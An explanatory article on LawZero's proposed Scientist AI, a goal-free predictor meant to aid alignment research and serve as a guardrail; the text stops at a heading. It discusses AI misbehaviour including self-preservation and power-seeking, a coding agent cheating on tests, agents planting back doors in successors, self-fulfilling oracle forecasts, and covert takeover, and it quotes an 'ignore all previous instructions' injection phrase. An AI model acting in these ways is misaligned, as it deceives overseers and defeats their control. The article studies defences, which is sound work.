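# Using a trustworthy probabilistic predictor to speed up alignment research and design safe AI agents

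## Predictors, agents and the idea of asking an AI for advice on alignment

The alignment problem is the difficulty of building AI systems that pursue the goals their designers intended. It arises because developers do not write goals into a modern AI system's code. Any goals it has result from training a neural network on data and feedback. One proposed aid is a probabilistic predictor, an AI system that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its best-known advocate is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. He and his nonprofit, LawZero, want to build a predictor that estimates probabilities honestly and has no goals, then use it to speed up alignment research and, later, to help design safe agents.

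*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways goals can go wrong in training, goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. In misspecification, the developers state a goal that allows readings they did not intend, and the system satisfies one of those readings instead. In misgeneralisation, the stated goal may be perfect, but the system learns a different one. The learned goal happens to produce the right behaviour throughout training and safety testing, and leads to different behaviour only in use. Both failures become more serious as systems become more capable, because a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and controls resources. Self-preservation and power-seeking can therefore appear as subgoals of aims that look harmless.

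Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, attribute much of the problem to how developers train language models. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text written by people, who have their own drives, and later training rewards answers for their effect on human evaluators. They argue that this produces "implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not be visible in the system's outputs. Flattering users is a mild present-day example.

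This complicates getting help with alignment from AI. Today's most capable assistants are trained with the same methods that cause the worry. If such an assistant has a hidden goal, it has a reason to give a misleading answer when a researcher asks whether a new training recipe is safe. The researcher would struggle to notice, since people mostly seek advice on things they cannot judge for themselves. A system with no goals could still be mistaken, but it would have no reason to mislead. The 2025 paper lists help with building smarter AI more safely as one of three uses for such a system, along with speeding up science in general and serving as a guardrail (a check that blocks an agent's action when the estimated probability of harm is too high). The paper describes agents as a particularly dangerous tool for building smarter AI.

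### What makes a system an agent

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. LawZero's non-technical overview *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, treats agency as a matter of degree and breaks it into three components.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and execute code. Goal-directedness is a tendency to favour some outcomes over others when all else is equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it selects moves that lead to wins. A classifier that only fits its observations as well as it can is not, but giving one class double weight introduces a preference. On this account, a language model that only models the distribution of human text has no goals either, but reinforcement learning, instruction tuning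 or the software around it can easily give it some. Intelligence, the remaining component, covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what the system has learned.

LawZero's proposed design, Scientist AI, would be high in intelligence but low in goals and affordances. According to the overview, removing any one of the three takes away much of the danger, because a highly intelligent system with goals but no affordances cannot affect the world, and one with many affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. "Non-agentic" here means having no goals about how the world turns out and little power to act on it.

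A useful adviser always has some affordances, however, because people act on its answers. A predictor that many laboratories consulted about their next system would have considerable influence. The proposal therefore depends mostly on the claim that the predictor lacks goals.

### What the predictor's number means

In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the predictor takes the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" as input and outputs 0.05. An ordinary language model also computes probabilities, but they measure how likely one string of words is to follow another. A model trained on a lot of text claiming that the Earth is flat would rate "flat" as a likely next word after "The Earth is". The predictor's number is meant to be the probability that the statement itself is true. To achieve this, LawZero plans to use a different form of training data, which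 presents a claim as something a particular source said.

The number comes from a prior and a body of data. A prior is the distribution of probability over possible accounts of the world before the data come in. Suppose there are only two theories of Montreal's weather. On one of them it rains on 2 per cent of New Year's Days, on the other on 10 per cent, and the prior gives each theory a probability of 0.5. The probability of rain is then 0.06. Now add data, say five New Year's Days that were all dry. The first theory gave that run a probability of 0.98⁵, or about 0.90, and the second gave it 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Reweighting the theories in proportion to these figures leaves them at roughly 0.60 and 0.40. This updated distribution is the Bayesian posterior, and the probability of rain under it is

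0.60 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.052,

which rounds to LawZero's 0.05. The real target has the same form on an enormous scale. In the 2026 paper the theories are causal models that a programmer could in principle write down, the prior favours those with short descriptions, and nobody can carry out the sum exactly. A neural network has to approximate it.

A single outcome can't show whether a probability of 0.05 was right. If the predictor gives rain a probability of 0.05 and it rains, that is surprising but doesn't refute the prediction. Testing calibration takes many answers. If the predictor is calibrated, then of a hundred statements to which it gave 0.05, about five should turn out true. Chance alone will move that count by two or so in either direction, so seven true statements would be no cause for concern, but twenty would show that the predictor had badly underestimated the probability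 of such events.

Calibration alone does not make a predictor useful. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better. If five of the hundred statements come true, a predictor that gives every statement a probability of 0.05 scores 0.0475. A predictor that gives 0.5 to ten statements, including the five that come true, and 0 to the other ninety is equally well calibrated but scores 0.025, because it separates the likely cases from the unlikely ones.

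Honesty is a separate property that concerns how a predictor arrives at its answer. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest when its prior, its class of models and its data determine its outputs, and the effects of giving an answer play no part. An honest predictor can be wrong because of a poor prior, thin data or too little computing power, but it cannot err on purpose. Suppose a laboratory asks for the probability that a new system will deceive its operators, and the evidence supports 0.2. An honest predictor returns something near 0.2. A predictor whose goals favoured the system's release might return 0.01. The laboratory could not detect this from the predictor's record on a hundred weather questions, since it could be perfectly calibrated wherever its answers did not affect those goals. Much of the dispute over the proposal is about whether anyone can establish honesty on questions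 whose answers nobody can yet check.

### From oracles to Scientist AI

The idea of a powerful AI that only answers questions, usually called an "oracle", is older than LawZero. *Thinking Inside the Box*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, discusses how to control and use one. Bengio and colleagues describe this line of work as trying to get the behaviour of a disinterested adviser by containing a superintelligence that already exists. In LawZero's terms, containment reduces the AI's affordances but leaves its goal-directedness unchanged.

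An oracle that aims only to be accurate can still cause trouble if its answers affect events, because it could choose forecasts that bring about their own truth. LawZero gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who wants to forecast the tournament correctly, and can make sure of it by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the game. Fornasiere and colleagues propose asking counterfactual questions instead, drawing on Armstrong's later paper with Xavier O'Rorke, *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). During training the predictor would face only questions of the form "what would be the probability of event Y if your answer to this query were q?", for various values of q, so that the real effects of its answers never feed back into what it learns. They add that getting accurate answers to such counterfactuals remains an open problem.

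Bengio, Cohen and their colleagues set out the plan for Scientist AI in February 2025, without equations. Their system has a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. They claimed that more computing power would make the system safer as well as more accurate, because its training objective has a single best solution. Bengio announced LawZero that June, as TIME reported in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, the group had $30 million and a little over a dozen researchers. Bengio said he planned to demonstrate the method on open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. His reason for needing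 that scale was that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

Two restatements followed in 2026. The non-technical overview recast the design as an estimator of probabilities and a generator that proposes hypotheses for the estimator to judge. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided that the estimator can evaluate them. The technical paper of June 2026 calls the two parts the Predictor and the Explainer, and surrounds them with a scaffold of ordinary, readable code that decides what to ask and what to release. It departs from the oracle tradition by proposing to train the boxed system with a method that makes preferences very unlikely to develop at all. It also proves a bound on the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor, subject to assumptions that it defends informally.

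### What exists in late 2026

Scientist AI is so far a design, a formal argument and some early experiments. As of late November 2026, there is no known public report of a trained predictor of this kind, although one may exist unpublished or overlooked. None of the three works listed on LawZero's *Research* page on 25 November reports one. The list omits the June paper, but that paper gives requirements for converting raw text into suitable training data without a finished algorithm for doing so, and it leaves empirical validation to future work. On 27 July LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources that LawZero called essential to training and evaluating "core components" at scale. This suggests that the large training runs were still to come.

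The one experiment on the page tests existing language models. Researchers at LawZero disturbed the internal activations of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models as the models processed a chosen sentence, either by masking some activations or by adding random noise, and then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could detect and locate the change, often with perfect accuracy. Since developers use this kind of masking during training, the researchers discuss whether a model might detect it and recognise that it is in training. The result is relevant to the dangers of current systems but doesn't show whether a Scientist AI would work.

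*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), a study from outside LawZero, tests whether ordinary language models already have one property that LawZero's training is meant to instil, which is coherence, or agreement among a system's own probabilities. For example, if a coherent system gives two theories probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and puts the chance of rain under them at 0.02 and 0.10, it must give 0.052 when asked directly for the chance of rain. Potash put such questions to seven models in separate calls, so that no answer could influence another, and used short records (a source's past accuracy, an inspection log) from which the model had to infer the hidden fact. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps, which persisted when the questions were reworded. Within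 every model, larger gaps went with larger errors relative to the true answer.

The best current models are somewhat coherent without LawZero's methods, at least on puzzles that have exact answers, though the main comparison uses only 90 such puzzles. Coherence also falls well short of honesty, because a system's answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong or strategic. LawZero's case for a new kind of training rests mainly on the absence of goals, which Potash did not set out to measure.

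Bengio has said that he would start from open-source models, but the June paper specifies a Predictor that does not begin as a pretrained language model, because such a model has already learned from raw text. Bengio and colleagues accept that retraining an existing model with their objective could provide evidence about the framework's advantages. The first trained predictor, if one appears, may well be a retrained model of this kind. Its success would support the method without showing that the full design can be built at a competitive scale.

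People who agree that alignment research needs AI help disagree about what kind of AI should give it. LawZero proposes building an honest predictor first and consulting it before anyone relies on more capable agents. Others would give the work to automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents that plan, run and write up the research themselves. They argue that such agents are already arriving and can do far more than answer questions. Sceptics argue that a sufficiently powerful predictor may still mislead the people who consult it, even if nobody meant it to have goals.

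## How a predictor would help with alignment research and agent design

LawZero's plan for using a predictor in alignment research starts from a general account of how science works. In the February 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle in which scientists form several theories that could explain their data, design and run an experiment for which the theories predict different results, add the result to the data and begin again. They claim that a system without goals can do most of the thinking in this cycle. Scientist AI would hold a probability for each theory, revise those probabilities as results came in, and propose experiments, while people ran them in the laboratory or in simulation.

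Much alignment research already has this shape, and its experiments are often cheap because the subjects are AI systems. Suppose a laboratory has a coding agent that sometimes cheats. It is supposed to write a working program, but it writes one that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Two theories could explain this. On the score theory, training has taught the agent to aim at passing tests by any available means. On the misunderstanding theory, the agent takes passing the tests to be all that the user wants. The evidence so far fits both equally well, so each has a probability of 0.5. (These numbers, and those that follow from them, are invented for illustration.)

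### Choosing an experiment

The laboratory can run only one of two experiments. In the ban experiment, it adds a plain instruction not to tailor the program to the tests. The chance of cheating is then 90 per cent if the score theory is true and 10 per cent if the misunderstanding theory is true. In the hard-task experiment, the instructions are unchanged but the tasks are harder, and the chances are 60 and 50 per cent respectively.

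The ban experiment is obviously better, and expected information gain measures how much better. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in 1956, according to *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026). It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

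which is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0 as the answer becomes certain. The expected information gain of an experiment is the mutual information between the theory T and the outcome Y:

I(T; Y) = H(T) − H(T | Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | T).

The first expression is the average amount by which seeing the outcome reduces uncertainty about the theory. The second is the amount by which knowing the theory would reduce uncertainty about the outcome. The two are always equal, as *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) points out, and the second is easier to calculate here.

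In the ban experiment, the overall chance of cheating is 0.5, so H(Y) is 1 bit. Once the theory is known, the chance is either 0.9 or 0.1. The entropy is 0.469 bits either way, so the gain is about 0.53 bits. In the hard-task experiment, the overall chance is 0.55, so H(Y) is 0.993 bits. Knowing the theory leaves an average of 0.985 bits, so the gain is about 0.007 bits. The laboratory would need at least 73 runs of the hard-task experiment to learn as much as from one run of the ban experiment.

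Real research offers too many possible experiments to score one by one. Bengio and colleagues propose training an experiment generator with GFlowNets, a technique for producing varied candidates, so that it generates more informative experiments more often. To reduce the computation, a second network learns from synthetic examples to estimate an experiment's information gain. Each example consists of a candidate experiment, a theory sampled from the predictor's current distribution, and an outcome sampled according to its probability under that theory. The network's training target is the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome's probability under the theory to its overall probability. In the ban experiment, if the sampled theory is the score theory and the agent cheats, the target is log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85. If the agent does not cheat, the target is log₂(0.1/0.5), or −2.32. Weighted by how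 often each occurs, these average 0.53, the figure already calculated.

Choosing experiments is the step in the cycle closest to pursuing a goal, and it needs its own safeguards. An information-seeking generator could propose dangerous or unethical experiments, so Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to screen the proposals as a guardrail. The generator could also propose tampering with the source of the data. They would rule such experiments out of scope and have the system treat its own computations as outside the world it is modelling. They add that a narrow network, trained by a general Scientist AI to cover only one field, may be enough for many investigations.

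Other researchers have tried parts of this cycle with ordinary language models. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026), the models propose competing explanations and a program picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain. The method separates information about which family of explanation is right from information about the numerical values within each family, because an experiment can score well by narrowing down a numerical value while hardly distinguishing between the explanations. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gives evidence that a model can judge how informative an experiment will be. The model simulated the results of experiments it had not seen and chose among them by expected information gain. It needed roughly 30 to 40 per cent fewer experiments than random choice to reach a given level of belief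 in the correct conclusion, and did slightly better than Claude Opus 5 working from a prompt. The advantage was largest on data from genetic association studies and on the genes that cancer cells depend on, and it disappeared on one other dataset.

These results make the experiment-choosing step plausible, but they come from biology, which has large collections of past results. A laboratory studying a new kind of agent has far fewer results to learn from. Information gain also compares only the theories already on the list, so the ban experiment could mislead if the agent cheats for some third reason.

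### One proposal from start to finish

Suppose the laboratory proposes to stop the cheating by retraining the agent on tasks whose instructions spell out what users want. This proposal assumes that the misunderstanding theory is correct. If the agent instead aims to pass tests, clearer instructions will not change that aim, and the agent may learn to cheat less visibly.

The scaffold, the readable code around the predictor, would turn the proposal into statements. One is "The agent cheats because it misunderstands its instructions", which gets 0.5. Another is "If the laboratory retrains the agent with this recipe, it will cheat on fewer than one task in a thousand." In the June 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, the Predictor can answer such a query directly, much as a person gives a first impression. Alternatively, the Explainer proposes intermediate statements and the system averages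 over them. Here the intermediate statements are the two theories. Say the Predictor gives the recipe a 0.8 chance of working if the misunderstanding theory is true and 0.1 if the score theory is. The answer is then

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45.

The system can return the intermediate statements with the probability. The researchers would see that the answer depends on why the agent cheats, and they could question the 0.8 or ask what it is based on. In a May 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said the system would also estimate how much to trust its own answers. This would help the laboratory because 0.45 could reflect a lot of evidence on both sides or almost none.

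Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the odds that releasing it would cause harm. If those odds are more than a set multiple of the odds of harm with no answer, the scaffold withholds the answer. In this example, we assume that the answer passes and that the ban experiment passes its own safety check. The researchers then run the experiment once.

| | Probability of the misunderstanding theory | Probability that the recipe works |
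|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| After it, if the agent cheats | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| After it, if the agent does not cheat | 0.90 | 0.73 |

If the agent cheats despite the ban, the laboratory should probably drop the proposal and save the cost of retraining. If it doesn't cheat, the decision depends on how much confidence the laboratory requires. If the laboratory requires a 0.95 probability that the recipe will work, the recipe still falls short, and repeating the experiment can't help, because even certainty that the misunderstanding theory is true would raise the probability only to 0.8. The laboratory should then ask why the recipe might fail even when its main assumption is true. Perhaps the retrained agent behaves well when instructions are clear but cheats again when users are vague. The laboratory could test this new theory in the same way.

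The example also shows a weakness in choosing experiments by how much they reveal about theories. The ban experiment yields 0.53 bits about why the agent cheats but only about 0.24 bits about whether the recipe will work, assuming that it bears on the recipe only through the theory. A laboratory with a decision to make should choose experiments by how much they inform that decision. LawZero's method allows this, since the scaffold could replace the theory with "the recipe works", but someone has to decide what the experiments are for.

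People, or code that people have written and can read, choose the recipe, run the experiment and set the standard for success, not the predictor. Bengio hopes eventually to build an agent from the same predictor by querying it about which actions would achieve a goal safely, but the research use does not depend on that.

### Two questions about superintelligent agents

Bengio and colleagues (2025) would use Scientist AI this way for two questions in particular: whether anyone can design a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe, or whether fundamental obstacles prevent it, especially as the agent's computing power grows; and, if such a design is possible, how to build it. They would also want to know whether the assurances could be absolute or only probabilistic, which experiments would settle the disagreements, and whether there is a path with strong assurances at every step. They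 ask for serious attempts to break any design that looks promising.

They do not assume that the first answer is yes. They also ask why anyone should build such a system, and give defence as one reason. A hostile group might turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, or a government might use an uncontrolled superintelligence as a threat. Treaties and regulation can make this less likely but cannot rule it out, so people may need a safe agent to protect them from an unsafe one.

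Their main argument for consulting a predictor concerns trust. An untrusted agent asked to help design a safe successor might have its own goals and pursue them by proposing a design with a hidden flaw, such as a back door in the code that could be used to take control of the finished system or change its behaviour. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio called the plan to have advanced agents speed up AI research "crazy dangerous", partly for this reason. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he added that AI systems may soon write code and algorithms too complicated for people to read in full, and a deceptive one could then put a back door into a successor more powerful than itself. Each generation would be better able to hide the next flaw, while the people reviewing the work would be no better at finding it.

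The argument holds even if it is uncertain whether the agent is deceptive. Bengio said in the interview that nobody, himself included, can guarantee that the companies' current safety methods will fail, but he regards even a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe as unacceptable.

It is less clear how the predictor would replace the agent as a designer. In a TIME essay, *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*, Bengio describes Scientist AI as a research and programming tool, but a system that returns probabilities does not write programs. People could write the code, or the generator that proposes hypotheses could also propose code. The generator's code might be flawed too, so the predictor would have to check it, for example by estimating the probability that it contains a back door. This check depends on the predictor answering honestly, which needs a separate argument.

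The same query works just as well on code written by an ordinary agent. If the predictor can find hidden flaws, a laboratory could let agents write the code and use the predictor to check it. If it can't, relying on the predictor to propose designs will not be much safer than relying on it to check agents' designs. Bengio's argument is therefore a good reason not to accept an agent's own assurance that its design is safe, but a weaker reason to keep agents out of the research altogether.

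### Asking for the research of a possible future

Before LawZero suggested getting alignment research out of a predictor, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposed asking one to predict the research itself. The paper treats a language model trained only to predict text as a predictor of what its data collection would pick up, in the way that a camera picks up whatever is in front of it. A prompt serves as evidence that certain text exists, and the model infers what sort of world would contain that text and what would come next. To get good alignment research, a researcher describes a situation in which people would have written some.

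Hubinger and colleagues tried a simple version of this on GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote a bland essay explaining that no single solution exists, which is a fair prediction of what an article with that title would say. When they presented the same title as a technical report from the Alignment Research Center, the model wrote a report that claimed to contain a full solution and outlined what it would cover. They point out that this was a prediction of a document that claims to solve the problem, and that they could not tell whether it was the model's best attempt at solving it.

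A more ambitious request would be to predict what will appear in 2050 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post alignment research. The model would have to work out a plausible course of events up to that date and write down what people had most likely discovered. This could bring forward decades of research. The imagined researchers would only have to find the answer, not put it into practice, so the request could even describe a world that nobody would want. One of the paper's examples is a nuclear war that sets back civilisation and halts AI development but leaves some alignment researchers alive to carry on. People in our world could use their results even if nobody in that one could.

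GPT-3.5 did not seem to make real predictions of this kind. When Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of it whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic, it often rejected those dated after 2022 but accepted the same text with an earlier date. They suggested training models on text in date order, or labelling each document with its date and web address so that a prompt could specify them. LawZero uses source labels for a different purpose, to distinguish claims from facts.

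One can safely ask a predictor for only so much, because the better the requested work is, the less likely it is that a human wrote it. An exceptionally strong game of chess implied exceptional human players in 1990 but a computer by 2022. Similarly, if asked for a complete solution to alignment within a year, the model may predict what a powerful AI would publish, and that AI might be trying to deceive its readers. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend asking only for work that the model can produce and that people could plausibly have written. They would run many short requests in parallel, because feeding one result into the next makes the world the model has to predict steadily stranger. For early models, they suggest a modest task, such as imitating one researcher through a long run of that person's best working days, to brainstorm, design experiments and criticise arguments.

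Hubinger and colleagues' predictor would produce ideas that people would have to evaluate, while LawZero's would evaluate ideas produced by something else. A laboratory could in principle use both, taking proposals from the first and using the second to estimate the probability that each one works.

Hubinger and colleagues and LawZero differ most on how a predictor could help judge whether a particular agent is safe. Hubinger and colleagues' predictor can only forecast what an observer would see. They say that people could probably trust its forecast that releasing an agent would ruin the world, and could use it to persuade the developers to stop. But people could not trust a forecast that the world would look fine, because a capable enough agent could take over and make everything look normal. The predictor could therefore help people reject a design but not approve one. LawZero wants a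 predictor that can do both, by estimating the probability of the harm itself, whether or not anyone would notice it.

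## The argument that the predictor's answers can be trusted

A laboratory that asks a predictor about a new kind of agent usually cannot check the answer, so it needs another reason to believe it. The June 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues is the fullest attempt to give one. Bengio told 80,000 Hours in an interview that if developers can build honesty into an AI, safety follows. In the paper, he and his colleagues first argue for accuracy, on the grounds that training moves the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, their standard of honesty. No real training run fully reaches the posterior, so they also argue for safety, claiming that an imperfect Predictor is very unlikely to make errors that add up to serious harm.

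### Facts, claims and explanations

The argument starts with the data. Developers would convert every record into one of two forms, a step Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. A factual observation records a measured value, the output of a program or a proven theorem. A communication act records that a named source said or wrote something at a particular place and date. Unless a record clearly belongs in the factual form, it becomes a communication act. "Hello!" becomes the fact that someone said hello, and a claim about the Earth in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ becomes the fact that the FAQ contained this claim in 2025.

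Contextualization is meant to make every record true, even when the claim inside it is false, and to avoid the imitation of human drives that ordinary pretraining produces. LawZero cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that training on text about undesirable behaviour makes a model more likely to reproduce that behaviour. After contextualization, the Predictor only has to account for the fact that somebody wrote such text. LawZero also expects this to weaken some familiar attacks, since "ignore all previous instructions" would reach the Predictor as a record of someone's words. Bengio and colleagues do not claim protection against an attacker who corrupts the conversion process.

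The Predictor still has to judge whether the claims are true. Consider the laboratory whose coding agent cheats on tests, and suppose its developers publish a report that the retrained agent no longer does so. The truth of that claim is a latent variable, something that the data bear on but do not directly record. Say that its prior probability is 0.5, and that the developers would publish such a report with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false, because they like to announce good news. The posterior probability is then

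(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

Now suppose the same report comes from an auditor who would publish it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. The report would then raise the probability to 0.9. Keeping the source with the claim lets the Predictor treat the two reports differently.

In training, the Explainer proposes statements that could account for a record, such as "the developers gain from good news", and the Predictor assigns their probabilities. When a record contains a claim, the Explainer must also propose that the claim is true. The Predictor then assigns this a probability, which training adjusts according to how well it helps explain the record. Without this requirement, the Predictor would get little practice with factual questions, because most records outside mathematics and science are communication acts. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive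 Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), a talk on an earlier version of the design, describes the requirement as forcing the model to commit at every step on whether the person's claim was true as well as on whether they made it. A researcher can then ask about the claim in factual form to get the Predictor's probability that it is true, instead of a prediction of what a person would say.

This works only if "the claim is true" means the same thing to the Predictor as it does to people. Bengio and colleagues assume it will because, they argue, a single shared meaning is the simplest way to explain a claim's many paraphrases and translations, the measurements that support it and the statements that contradict it. They suggest testing the assumption with such variations. When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might be hard, he named this assumption. He had arguments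 that the meanings of latent variables should not drift, but he could not completely rule out that they would.

The assumption is harder to justify for alignment questions than for most others. Rain in Montreal appears in the data as a measurement, so the Predictor can learn what "rain" means from thousands of cases. Bengio and colleagues class the intentions of agents as unobservable, so "the agent intends to deceive its operators" would never appear as a factual observation, and the Predictor would have to learn its meaning entirely from its connections to other statements. They also accept that they have only partly solved the related problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is to get a model to report what it knows.

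### Training towards the posterior

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the Predictor is from its target. Bengio and colleagues require a loss that is zero if and only if every answer equals the posterior probability. They then assume that with enough computing power the Predictor gets close to the posterior on nearly all the questions it will face in use. Under this assumption, they show that the share of questions with confident errors shrinks towards zero as training continues. An example of such an error is giving a statement a probability above 0.95 when its posterior probability is below 0.90.

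Bengio describes this as a one-sided kind of honesty. The system may answer "unknown" when it could have worked out the truth, but people can trust it when it is confident. Most questions about harm, such as whether an agent will cause an accident next year, have no certain answer. He would instead ask whether the posterior probability of an accident lies between 0.90 and 0.95. That is a mathematical question with a definite answer, although computing it may be very hard.

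The guarantee limits only the overall share of questions on which the Predictor is overconfident, which matters for alignment research because its questions may be rare. Suppose one question in ten thousand is about the safety of a new kind of agent. The Predictor could be overconfident about all of them and still have a failure rate of only one in ten thousand. More training would eventually correct this, but the accuracy results don't show how much is enough. Bengio and colleagues recommend wide safety margins and more frequent abstention in the meantime.

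### Training that ignores consequences

Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove any reward for influencing the events that the Predictor forecasts, as the footballer does when he throws the game. The loss, the update rule and the choice between saved versions must not favour a Predictor because of what its answers cause in the world. This rules out reinforcement learning on real outcomes. It also rules out deploying several versions and keeping the one with the smallest errors, since a version could achieve that by making its own forecasts come true.

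The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers. It treats the release of an answer as an action imposed from outside, and estimates what would follow if the system published, for example, 0.2. The training data are fixed, and training does not reward the Predictor for causing a result. If people later observe the effects of an answer, they may add those effects as ordinary records to the data for another training run.

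Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. If some possible futures are exchanged for others that are equally likely given the past, training should treat a Predictor and its counterpart in the exchanged world alike. They prove that such exchanges don't change the posterior.

In one of their examples, a number starts at zero and moves one step left or right at each turn. The system publishes the probability that the next step will go right, and a higher published probability makes a step to the right more likely. The world looks the same if left and right are swapped, so a Predictor that respects this symmetry must push left at −5 as hard as it pushes right at +5. It therefore cannot steer the number towards +10 from every position, because it would have to push right at both −5 and +5. It could still steer the number towards zero, because pushing left at +5 and right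 at −5 is symmetrical.

The protection thus covers only goals that break a symmetry of the world, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how many harmful goals do so. They add that the property is hard to test from a system's answers, and that more work is needed on exactly how the mathematical version relates to the plain ban on rewarding consequences.

### When the system withholds an answer

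The Predictor has no interest in whether its answers do harm, so the scaffold has to deal with harm explicitly. The designers specify a harmful event in ordinary language. To compare the risks with and without the answer, the scaffold calculates

rise in log-odds = logit(probability if released) − logit(probability if not released),

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). If the rise reaches a set threshold, the system returns "no prediction". An answer that lowers the risk counts as a rise of zero and goes through.

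In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent probability that they would and a 30 per cent probability that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the system withholds it. LawZero does not specify the probability of harm when no answer is given. The table uses an assumed value of 1 per cent, and adds two invented cases and a threshold of 0.5.

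| Risk of harm with no answer | Risk if the system releases the answer | Rise in log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.69 | No prediction |
| 1% | 30% | 3.75 | No prediction |
| 30% | 40% | 0.44 | Answer released |

The rule depends on the proportional change in the odds. It is strict when harm is unlikely and lenient when harm is already likely, so it allows an answer that raises the risk from 30 to 40 per cent.

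Small rises can also accumulate. If ten answers each raise the log-odds by 0.4, all ten pass the rule for single answers, but together they could raise the log-odds by 4, which takes a risk from 0.1 per cent to about 5 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit on the total rise over the whole period of use, and point out that the rule for single answers does not guarantee that this limit is met. They suggest giving the system a risk budget to use across its answers, but leave the details to later work.

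### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The central safety result, Theorem 5.26, uses the total limit to define danger. A Predictor is dangerous if using it, with the guardrail on, would raise the log-odds of the harmful event above the limit, compared with a system that never answers. The posterior supplies the probabilities for this comparison. The theorem states that, at every step of training,

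probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose we sort an enormous number of networks with random starting weights into narrow bands by their loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band. Training may make dangerous networks more common within a band than they were among the random networks, by a factor of at most C_bad.

By these definitions, the dangerous share of any band after training is at most C_bad times its starting share, and so at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability of a dangerous Predictor is the average of the bands' shares, weighted by how often training lands in each band, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell. Suppose the starting share is one in a million in a high-loss band and one in ten million in a low-loss band, and training multiplies either by at most 100. The shares after training are then at most one in 10,000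 and one in 100,000, so the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 10,000, however often training lands in each band.

The theorem does not show that either factor is small. If R_shell were one in a million and C_bad were a million, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out. Bengio and colleagues assume that C_bad exists and argue informally that both factors are small, though they accept that nobody can directly compute either. They argue that R_shell is small because serious harm requires a particular pattern of errors, and few of the ways a Predictor can be wrong fit that pattern. They expect C_bad to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors. Consequence-invariance is a reason to believe the assumption about C_bad, but the proof does not use it.

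The argument also depends on the posterior being safe. Bengio and colleagues assume that a guardrail using the exact posterior would stay within the total limit, because otherwise even perfect training would lead to a dangerous system. A simpler result in an appendix relies on this assumption and the accuracy argument, but not on the claim about C_bad. It shows that with unlimited training, the Predictor reaches the posterior and becomes equally safe. It doesn't establish whether the Predictor is safe if training stops earlier.

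Training could produce a dangerous Predictor even if such Predictors are very rare among possible networks. In his 2025 talk, Bengio compared them to winning strategies in Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes about a hundred moves, a random player wins with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Yet Go programs now beat the best human players, because training rewards them for winning. Accurate Predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and the plan relies on training to find them. The safety claim therefore depends on training not steering towards dangerous Predictors, even by accident. Bengio and colleagues propose a check for accidental steering. Researchers would take networks with the same loss and see whether features available to the training algorithm, such as the size of the gradients, predict which ones are dangerous. If they do, C_bad could be large.

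### How one mistake can become ten thousand

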